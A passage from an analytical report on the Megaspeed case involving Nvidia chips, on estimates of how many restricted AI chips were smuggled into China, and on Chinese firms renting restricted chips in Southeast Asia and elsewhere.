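Much of what Washington knew about Megaspeed's chips came from Nvidia, which profited from selling them. Megaspeed was also still an Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026, a status that helps an operator win customers. If Nvidia reported that a partner's chips were missing, it would lose a customer and invite questions about its own sales. But Megaspeed's imports, worth $4.6 billion over almost three years, account for a small part of Nvidia's revenue, and a smuggling scandal could hurt Nvidia far more than losing one customer.

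Nvidia has given different accounts of its dealings with Megaspeed. It now says that it banned all sales and shipments to the company in June 2025, a date the US government's account supports, although the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacements. But in November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. In about August 2026 its general counsel, Tim Teter, told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity around Alice Huang. These statements can all be true, since a company may drop a customer without being told to, but they leave it unclear whether Nvidia acted out of concern about the chips or about the publicity.

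The GB300s that reached Malaysia five months after Nvidia's ban suggest a more practical weakness. Server builders may already hold chips and unfilled orders when Nvidia refuses to sell to a customer. Reuters found an $804 million GB300 order from a supplier with ownership ties to Inspur, and the November 2025 imports were worth $787 million, so these may be largely the same machines. If so, the ban either did not bind Nvidia's partners or did not reach them in time. Nvidia could have known much more by requiring every server builder to report its sales to Megaspeed by serial number.

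Nvidia also contacted officials investigating its customer. In late summer 2025 Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for chip controls, and asked whether BIS had played a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce halted its investigation and handed the case to the Justice Department after Teter approached investigators and told them a senior Commerce official had agreed to the contact. Commerce officials deny that the senior official told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the case.

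In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal relationship with Alice Huang and was returning to the job before the end of the month. Staff who are supposed to question a customer may hesitate if that customer is close to their chief executive. It is not publicly known whether this happened at Nvidia, and its board has opened an independent investigation. Attorney General Todd Blanche said prosecutors had found no evidence that Nvidia or Jensen Huang committed a crime, according to Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026). However, an inspector can have a conflict of interest without committing a crime, and BIS would have had the same reason to make its own count if the Huangs had never met.

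### The inquiries and Megaspeed's reply

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official timeline. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement does not announce any charges or specify a number of chips.

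Congress has pressed both Megaspeed and the Commerce Department. A US senator had already asked Commerce to investigate possible diversion when Singapore police announced in October 2025 that they were looking into "suspected breaches of our domestic laws". EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell more recently challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November 2026 that Singapore's investigation was continuing.

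The day before, BIS had put Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four Megaspeed subsidiaries and Alibaba's Apex on the Entity List, its list of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. BIS will by default refuse them licences for anything subject to the EAR, including spare parts. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason given in the rule, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. BIS did not have to prove that any chip had been diverted. The listing makes new hardware and repairs harder to get but does not remove the chips Megaspeed already has. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips.

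Megaspeed says that it cooperated with US inspections. On 12 November 2026 it announced that an American law firm would carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). It has published no result. A total close to 136,000 would be strong evidence against large-scale diversion if the lawyers matched serial numbers to the original sales and saw the machines running. Without those checks, the total would be much weaker evidence, because Megaspeed chose the firm and is paying it. The census also can't show who has been using the chips.

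Outsiders have had little success in checking whether MegaSpeed's computing capacity matches its imports. In *MegaSpeed*, a review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel followed the company's large build-out in Malaysia and identified Alibaba as its main customer, but they could not get access to any of its cloud services to test them. That could be because one large customer had reserved most of the capacity, or because the capacity was smaller than the imports suggest.

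### What an ownership check can establish

A search of Singapore's company register shows Swiftdata, Tan and the dates on which each replaced a predecessor, but reveals much less about who was in charge. Alice Huang's term as managing director ended in November 2023, yet the US government says she was chief executive when its agents interviewed her in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left only on 30 August 2025. A seller who relied on the list of directors would have missed her for more than a year and a half.

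The search can also stop too early. Nvidia's statement that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and C4ADS's finding that its ultimate owners may have Chinese ties could both be correct, because the registered shareholder is a Singapore company. To go further, a seller needs to know who owns Swiftdata, whether those people hold the shares for someone else, and who can appoint or dismiss Tan. Sellers can ask for this information and refuse to supply a customer who won't give it, but they can't compel a bank or an offshore registry to confirm it. Criminal investigators sometimes can, with help from the other government.

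Proof that Megaspeed has a Chinese owner might not establish that it needed licences, because a Chinese citizen can own a company that is run from Singapore. But if investigators showed that its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, then from the day the headquarters test took effect, Megaspeed would have needed licences to import controlled chips. Swiftdata took over Megaspeed in November 2023, the month that test began. The timing may be a coincidence, but investigators have good reason to ask who arranged the transfer and why.

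Failing to find a Chinese parent would be much less conclusive. Apex could pay for racks and reserve their computing power for three years without owning any shares in Megaspeed, so a seller who wants to know whom a Singaporean operator serves should check its customer contracts and the source of its deposits as well as its shareholders.

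## How much leaks, and how anyone can know

No government publishes a count of the restricted chips in China, so researchers have to estimate the number from partial evidence. Some add up the known smuggling cases and scale up the total to allow for undiscovered ones. Others estimate how many dealers sell restricted chips in China and how many each one sells. Researchers can also compare one country's export records with its trading partner's import records.

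Epoch AI combined the first two methods in April 2026. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. At the top of the interval, smuggling would have supplied more than legal imports and Chinese factories combined.

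### Adding up the known cases

Epoch AI listed the allegations of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Super Micro, with about 141,000 H100e, and Megaspeed, with about 111,000, make up almost 90 per cent of the total. The other cases are far smaller, such as Aperia in Singapore, with about 10,000 H100e, and Hsu's company in Texas, with 1,776, a figure taken from a plea deal. Some of the remaining figures are based on what dealers told journalists.

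An allegation can be false, and a diverted chip may never reach China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that about 80 per cent of what is reported is accurate, with a 90 per cent interval of 61 to 94 per cent. It also gives the two large cases their own ranges. Prosecutors say most of the servers Company-1 ordered for the Super Micro defendants went to China, so Epoch AI counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers. For Megaspeed, where nobody has shown that any chip reached China, it counts anything from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips.

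The middle of each range gives a rough idea of what these discounts do:

106,000 (Super Micro) + 55,000 (Megaspeed) + 30,000 (all others) = 191,000 H100e

191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e

So the known cases probably put something like 150,000 H100e into China, a little over half of the headline 282,000.

### The detection rate

The next step is to divide by the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI's median for this detection rate is about 25 per cent, so the estimated total is 150,000 divided by 0.25, or 600,000. Epoch AI itself uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input and calculates the total. This gives a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

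The result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. The same 150,000 H100e in known cases would mean a total of 1.5 million if 10 per cent of smuggling has come to light, but fewer than 190,000 if 80 per cent has.

Epoch AI gives two ranges for this rate: 10 to 80 per cent in its main text, and 10 to 60 per cent, with a median of 24.5, in a footnote. The model probably used the footnote's range, because its median fits a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities like this. The median of such a distribution is the square root of the product of the two ends of the interval, which is 24.5 for 10 and 60 but about 28 for 10 and 80. The choice of range mainly affects the low end of the estimated total. At 60 per cent detection, the 150,000 H100e imply a total of 250,000.

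Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. For its own figure, Epoch AI drew on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argues that the rate for chips should be higher than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can use old invoices and emails to uncover earlier shipments. That is a good reason to expect a higher rate, but it gives no basis for estimating how much higher. Tax authorities can audit randomly chosen returns to learn how much evasion their ordinary audits miss, but nobody has done this with buyers of AI chips.

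The share of leakage that comes to light may be low. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that one US export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia at the time. Cases also take a long time to become public, so a rate that is right for 2024 is probably too high for late 2025.

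On the other hand, a 25 per cent rate would mean that about 450,000 H100e reached China without anyone outside the trade finding out. That would take about five more schemes the size of the Super Micro case, or about 250 the size of Hsu's. Large schemes leave more paperwork and involve more people, so they should be easier to find. If most of the big ones have already been found, the true total is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

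### Counting sellers in China

Dealers in China advertise openly, so reporters have been able to count them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and made direct contact with 25. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Grunewald and Fist ran their own search of three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for the rest, so

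57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400.

Few listings gave any stock figure, and some listings were probably fake. Grunewald and Fist treat them mainly as evidence that a market exists.

For their main estimate, they assumed between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The middle values, again geometric means, are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips a year each, or roughly 118,000 chips in total. The low ends give fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high ends give 1.8 million. They also allowed for a second route, in which between one and ten cloud companies each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert at least 40 per cent of them, but gave it only about a one-in-five chance of being a major route in 2024. Their overall median was around 140,000 chips.

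The estimate's weak point is sales per vendor. News reports collected by Grunewald and Fist suggest an average of about 200 chips per vendor a year, the bottom of the range they used, which would come to 15,000 chips for 75 vendors. They went higher because reporters had found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and a few dealers of that size would outsell all the rest combined. This is reasonable, but the estimate then depends mostly on how many very large dealers there are, and reporters have met only a few.

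Counting vendors has since become harder. A Caijing magazine article from October 2026, republished by 华尔街见闻 as *倒卖B300*, follows a trader who flew to Shenzhen to find servers with Nvidia's B300, a newer Blackwell chip. Outside a hotel where an owner was said to be staying, he found forty or fifty people waiting, and everyone he asked was a middleman like him. After two months he had not completed a sale. If dozens of people are offering the same server, counting sellers could greatly overstate the stock. Some of the stock also leaves China again. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that one Shenzhen vendor sells to Russians and Iranians too.

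Epoch AI extended the CNAS method to 2025, using a wider range of 20 to 200 vendors because reporters had published fewer counts that year. It then assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers a reporter could find, and scaled up its estimate to include the rest. The median estimate for the two years is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Combining the two estimates

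Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so the estimates from known cases and from sellers should match. Their medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are close given their wide intervals. However, the two estimates share some evidence. Three of the larger dealers appear in both sets of cases, and some of the servers that reporters saw on sale in 2025 may be the ones in the Super Micro indictment.

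Epoch AI gives more weight to the known cases, yet the combined median of 660,000 is nearer to the resale figure. This is because it averages the two simulations draw by draw, and both have a long tail of very high values. Suppose that two estimates each have an equal chance of being 300, 600 or 1,500. Both have a median of 600. Drawing one value from each and averaging them gives nine equally likely results:

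300, 450, 450, 600, 900, 900, 1,050, 1,050, 1,500

The median is now 900, because one high draw raises the average more than one low draw lowers it. Extreme results are also rarer. The chance of a result of 1,500 has fallen from one in three to one in nine, because both draws now have to be high. This is why Epoch AI's combined interval is narrower than either of the separate ones.

Whether the interval should narrow is debatable. Averaging lets a high error in one estimate cancel a low error in the other, which makes sense if the errors are unrelated. If one of the methods may be badly wrong, taking each draw at random from one estimate or the other would be safer. The median would then fall between 530,000 and 700,000, and the interval would stay about as wide as the originals.

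The bottom of the combined interval, 290,000, is not a minimum established by proven cases, although it happens to be close to the 282,000 H100e in the known allegations. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, but its own model gives at least a one-in-twenty chance that it isn't.

### The estimates year by year

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added an estimate for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI put all three sets of results on the same scale. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

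| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100e | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch AI's figures are 25 to 30 per cent higher by number of chips but about 54 per cent higher in H100e, because its mix of chips is newer, with Blackwells making up about half in 2025. The shift to newer chips also explains most of the growth in Epoch's estimate between 2024 and 2025, when the H100e total triples but the number of chips rises by only two thirds.

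ChinaTalk's total for both years is 452,000 H100e, but it counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e. In the CNAS model, about a third of those chips were A100s, which are much slower than H100s. Using Epoch AI's conversion lowers the total to about 415,000 H100e.

The 2025 figure has a more serious weakness. ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e until the Super Micro indictment became public, and 312,000 afterwards. An estimate of hidden smuggling should already allow for large schemes that nobody has found yet, so discovering one shouldn't raise it by 30 per cent. ChinaTalk's interval is still the narrowest for 2025, and it is probably too narrow.

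These three studies agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number, and Epoch AI built half of its model on the CNAS method. If Grunewald and Fist put sales per vendor too high, all three estimates are too high.

### Comparing two countries' trade records

Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on known cases or sellers. When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs an import. A smuggler has a strong reason to hide the server from Malaysian officials, who have required a permit for such exports since 2025. The smuggler has less reason to hide it from Chinese officials, because China doesn't enforce the American rules. Smuggling should therefore show up as Chinese imports without matching Malaysian exports.

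*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) reports a gap of this kind. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted entirely of AI servers, at the same price per unit of computing power as in the Super Micro case, it would come to about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median for all routes. The $3.2 billion is also about 240 times the value of the shipments that C4ADS found through Vietnam, India and Malaysia by searching trade records for named chips.

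But trade records often disagree when nobody is smuggling. Import values usually include freight and insurance and export values don't, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. These differences are normally small and couldn't turn $0.6 billion into $3.8 billion. Other causes could matter much more:

- **Routing.** Import statistics normally list goods by country of origin, while the exporting country lists the destination it knows about. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a distributor in Hong Kong who sells them on to Shenzhen, China records Malaysia and Malaysia records Hong Kong. Malaysia does build servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor since 2023 and that Super Micro's new capacity there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month.
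- **Classification.** One customs office may call a shipment servers and the other may call it computer parts. The codes are also too broad to single out AI hardware. Tom's Hardware's *massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to malaysia* points out that they don't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops.

A wrong label can also be deliberate. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized servers declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they announced that they had intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Had officers missed the two shipments, Malaysia's export statistics would not have counted either as servers. Together they were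 worth about $25 million, less than 1 per cent of the gap for the two previous years.

Malaysia was certainly importing enough hardware for substantial leakage to be possible. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese figures showing that $4.9 billion worth of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia makes, went there in 2024 and $6.45 billion worth in the first four months of 2025. But companies were building large data centres in Malaysia, which would explain much of the increase.

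The gap is good evidence that something is wrong with the Malaysian export figures, and large-scale smuggling is a plausible explanation. It is weaker evidence for any particular number of chips. It could also understate the smuggling, since China's records should list a server built in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia as Taiwanese if the importer declares its origin honestly. An analyst could learn more from the average value per machine. An ordinary server costs thousands of dollars and an eight-chip Nvidia server costs hundreds of thousands, so a high average would rule out most innocent explanations that involve ordinary servers.

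### The H20 ban and demand for smuggled chips

The amount of smuggling also depends on what Chinese companies can buy legally. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits BIS set in 2023, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them before BIS began to require a licence in April 2025. Those chips amount to only about 224,000 H100e, because an H20 does far less arithmetic per second than an H100. But the H20 also moves data to and from memory quickly, which matters more for running a finished model than for training one, and ChinaTalk describes it as arguably better than the H100 for running models. The H100e figure therefore understates what Chinese companies lost when the licence requirement took effect.

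Smugglers were ready to supply a substitute. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips entered China between April and July 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. One dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth. Epoch AI had assumed that a vendor would rarely sell more than 12,000 chips a year, but it raised that figure to 40,000 for these months.

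The H20 ban probably increased smuggling, but it is hard to say by how much, because Blackwell chips were reaching the market in large numbers at about the same time and Chinese companies would have wanted them anyway. After the United States lifted the ban in July 2025, grey-market demand seemed to fall. China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling picked up again.

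More recent evidence comes mostly from prices. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, so smugglers were evidently keeping up with demand. By April 2026, a B300 server with a factory price of about $550,000 cost 5.5 million to 7 million yuan in Shenzhen, according to the Caijing article. On 10 October it cost more than 17 million yuan, or about $2.5 million. Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) found offers of up to $3.4 million in November, and The Star's *Nvidia servers hit US$3mil in China’s grey market as US closes loopholes* (2026) put the price at about $3 million in early December.

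Prices rose even though legal supply was improving. The Star's *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (2026) reported in July that Beijing was letting AI companies buy the H200 to ease a shortage of computing power for training. The H200 is a generation older than the B300, so it may be a poor substitute. The high prices show that buyers want more B300s than smugglers can deliver, but smuggling hasn't necessarily fallen, because demand could have grown faster than a rising supply.

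### What would narrow the range

Megaspeed is the obvious place to start, because its missing chips make up almost two fifths of the known allegations. At a 25 per cent detection rate, the rough arithmetic above puts total smuggling at about 435,000 H100e if all 50,000 missing chips were found where they should be, and about 790,000 if they had all gone to China. Evidence at Liaw's trial, due in March 2027, could also show how much of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers reached China.

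Better records would help track future shipments. Grunewald and Fist drafted a rule that would require owners to report to BIS whenever more than 100 controlled chips changed hands or moved abroad within three months, and to list each chip's serial number. Smugglers would lie or fail to report, but if one of those chips later appeared in China, investigators could look up its last reported owner. Chips with a way to verify their location would make this easier still.

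None of this measures the detection rate, which is the largest source of uncertainty. The best way to measure it would be through random audits, like those tax authorities use to estimate evasion. BIS could choose 100 chips at random from Nvidia's sales to Southeast Asia and send inspectors to find each one and switch it on. If ten were missing, the true share of missing chips would probably be between 5 and 18 per cent, a much tighter range than anyone has now. Inspectors would need the host governments' permission and the owners' cooperation, and they could not count a chip as either present or missing if they were refused access to it.

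## Renting restricted chips in another country

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, rented about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes 32 racks that an Indonesian company operates in Jakarta. At 72 chips a rack, they hold 2,304 chips. INF Tech would have needed a US licence to buy the chips but, like Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, could rent them without one.

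### How a rental works

A developer that needs a few chips for an afternoon can rent them by the hour from a shared pool. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, so the customer usually reserves a dedicated cluster, a group of machines in one place that are linked by fast cables and used by no one else. The data-centre operator owns the machines. Some operators sign a long lease with a large customer before borrowing against the expected rent, according to the South Korean news report *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026).

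These leases can come close to ownership. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's coming capacity in contracts of five to seven years, which is probably most of a chip's useful life. It also reports that the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200 chips, or $80,000 a chip. A server with eight of the newer B300s had a factory price of about $550,000, or $69,000 a chip, so Tencent's rent would more than pay for the hardware, although it also has to cover buildings and electricity.

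The tenant then has to get its training data to the cluster. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia, or about 2,400 chips if each server held the usual eight. The engineers planned to train a model on the servers and take it back to China. They had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program, because large changes would be difficult once the data had left China.

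The engineers had a practical reason to carry the data in suitcases, whether or not they also wanted secrecy. Wccftech's *After smuggling chips, Chinese engineers now sneak hard drives into Malaysia* reports that flying was faster than sending the data over the internet. At one gigabit per second, 80 terabytes takes a little over a week to send, and at a tenth of that speed it takes more than two months. Malaysia was checking the Journal's account in June 2025, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

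Getting the trained model out is much easier. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, which the one-gigabit line could carry in just over two hours. The tenant can then run the model on any suitable chips it has in China.

The operator knows who signed the contract and pays, but it may not know whose model is on its machines. The tenant could be a subsidiary or a reseller, and Wccftech mentions a Singaporean subsidiary in the hard-drive case. A large developer can also split its work among several operators so that none sees the total. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, though Tan notes that they are technically able to. Nvidia and the server builder are even further removed from the user than the operator is.

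### Why most rentals were lawful

The legal position came from an advisory opinion unrelated to AI. In October 2008 an applicant asked BIS whether cloud computing fell under the EAR. BIS (2009) answered that the service of providing computing capacity did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

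BIS also concluded that the provider does not normally export the data that a customer produces on rented machines, because the benefit goes to the customer. A foreign customer does not count as the exporter either, because the EAR define an exporter as someone in the United States. BIS was not considering trained AI models in 2009, but under the same reasoning a customer could take one to its home country without making the provider an exporter.

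BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with software that foreign customers use on an American server without downloading it. BIS again found no export of software, but said there might be an export of technology. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) treats the two opinions as the reason data centres could offer remote access to customers in countries where exporting the chips themselves required a licence.

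A dedicated cluster differs from the service that BIS considered in 2009, which the applicant had described as a shared pool where nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. BIS relied on this description when it decided that an existing ban on access by nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, did not cover such pools. An operator that has set aside 32 racks for one tenant knows which machines the tenant is using. But BIS's main finding rested on the customer receiving no goods, and the tenant of a dedicated cluster receives none either.

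Several exceptions applied before the remote-access rule of November 2026:

- **Weapons.** US persons needed a licence for any service that they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.
- **Software and manuals.** A provider that sent the customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions was exporting them.
- **Sanctions.** The Treasury Department's separate rules could forbid services to particular countries or people.
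- **Military intelligence.** BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider, or helping a Chinese-headquartered company to train a model, could need a licence if the supplier or helper had "knowledge" that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid liability just because it lacked proof. The law firm Miller & Chevalier argues in *Trade Compliance Flash* that the 2025 statement put cloud providers on notice about Chinese customers and might let BIS treat them as having known. Still, a provider that never looks at a customer's work will seldom learn that a model is for military intelligence. BIS also warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training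 models that might support such uses, even without proving a violation.

The Entity List's effect on tenants is less clear. The list restricts the supply of American goods, and on the 2009 reasoning a tenant receives none, so being listed may not have prevented a company from renting. Press reports nonetheless often say that INF Tech or ByteDance could rent because neither was listed. Tan expects that the restrictions would cover listed companies automatically if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that their position was not already settled. A supplier that shipped chips knowing they were for a listed tenant would have taken a much greater legal risk than one that shipped them for ByteDance.

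BIS's one other tool was to attach conditions to a chip's export licence that limited whom the foreign data centre served. According to Tan, it had not historically used that power on remote access. For a Malaysian operator with no Chinese parent, there would usually have been no licence to attach conditions to.

### Who has been renting

The table lists the arrangements with published sizes, counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100e. All the entries come from press reports. None of the arrangements involves an allegation that the rental itself was illegal.

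| Tenant | Operator or location | Size | H100e | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese company | Malaysia | About 300 servers | Unknown | Engineers arrived in March 2025 |
| INF Tech | Indonesian operator, Jakarta | About 2,300 chips | 5,800 | Access obtained by November 2025 |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 chips | 37,500 | Agreed in December 2025 |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 chips | 90,000 | Planned in March 2026 |
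| ByteDance | Indonesia | Over 7,000 chips | 17,500 | Under consideration in March 2026 |

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had been leasing H100 servers in Malaysia from Aolani, a Singapore-based operator, since February 2025, according to *ByteDance's $2.5 billion Malaysia play exposes the limits of AI export controls* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* puts the hardware for a new plan at about $2.5 billion, whereas Aolani was then operating about $100 million worth. It is unclear who would pay for the rest. Aivres, which also supplied Megaspeed, was to build the servers. Reuters could not verify the plan, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*, so the planned 90,000 H100e should not count as computing power that ByteDance already had.

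Nvidia did not object. According to Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips*, the company said that the rules "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries" and that it reviews its cloud partners before they receive chips. Aolani said that ByteDance would be one of many customers. Even if so, ByteDance would dominate the business, because its cluster is worth 25 times Aolani's existing hardware.

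Some larger tenancies have no published chip count. TechSpot reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their newest language models in Southeast Asia, which a Singapore data-centre executive called "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers. 황 reports that DayOne, a Singapore company expanding in Johor, earned 69 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters presumes is ByteDance. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times analysis, which found that companies with some Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The analysis counts buildings rather than chips and includes any with even one Chinese customer, so it does not show that a third of the region's chips serve China.

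Chinese users have also rented from American companies. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Shenzhen University, which has government links, accessed A100s and H100s through Amazon's cloud. Reuters found this in Chinese procurement documents. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organizations that have sought restricted technology through cloud services in third countries.

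### Estimating the total

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, approached the total from above and below. For the upper bound she began with Epoch AI's estimate of all the AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon had supplied from 2022 to the end of 2025, about 20 million H100e, and removed what Chinese customers could not be renting:

1. Taking out sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud service leaves about 16 million.
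2. Taking out what the leading US AI developers use at cloud providers leaves about 11 million.
3. Sorting through Epoch AI's "Other" category, a mixed group of Nvidia's remaining customers, leaves about 9 million.

The second step is difficult because cloud companies do not publish how much computing power each developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* names the main suppliers (Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave for OpenAI, and Google and Amazon for Anthropic) but warns against assuming that either developer rents all of a supplier's capacity. Cloud companies also keep hardware for their own products. Google, for example, has almost 4 million H100e in chips of its own design, but does not rent out any that it uses for its own services.

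The 9 million is therefore a very high ceiling on what Chinese companies could rent, about five times all the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates is in China. King's lower bound, based on reported rentals, is about 670,000 H100e, or 7 per cent of the ceiling. She thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound if the reports are accurate. It could well be higher, since reporters are unlikely to have found every rental, but reports of large deals often describe clusters that are not yet running.

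ChinaTalk's simulation assigns a range to each known project and applies a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. Its median estimate is about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor that Oracle, an American company, supplies and ByteDance uses. The multiplier has the same weakness as the detection rate in smuggling estimates, because nobody has measured what share of rentals becomes public. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese-headquartered firms, but none would say.

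The arrangements in the table come to about 151,000 H100e, less than a quarter of King's lower bound. More than two thirds of that 151,000 was only planned or under consideration. Both totals therefore depend mainly on a few very large clusters. If they are roughly right, Chinese companies were renting at least as much computing power as smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled amount is 660,000 H100e.

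King says that a million rented H100e would raise China's computing power by at least 80 per cent. On ChinaTalk's own figures the increase is about 56 per cent, because it puts the total inside China, including smuggled chips, at 1.82 million. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of connection delays. This seems mistaken, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with each other, but the engineers who start the run can be thousands of kilometres away. A reader commenting on the article suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle, which is consistent with the trouble the engineers with the suitcases took over their data.

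### Whether rental is better than smuggling

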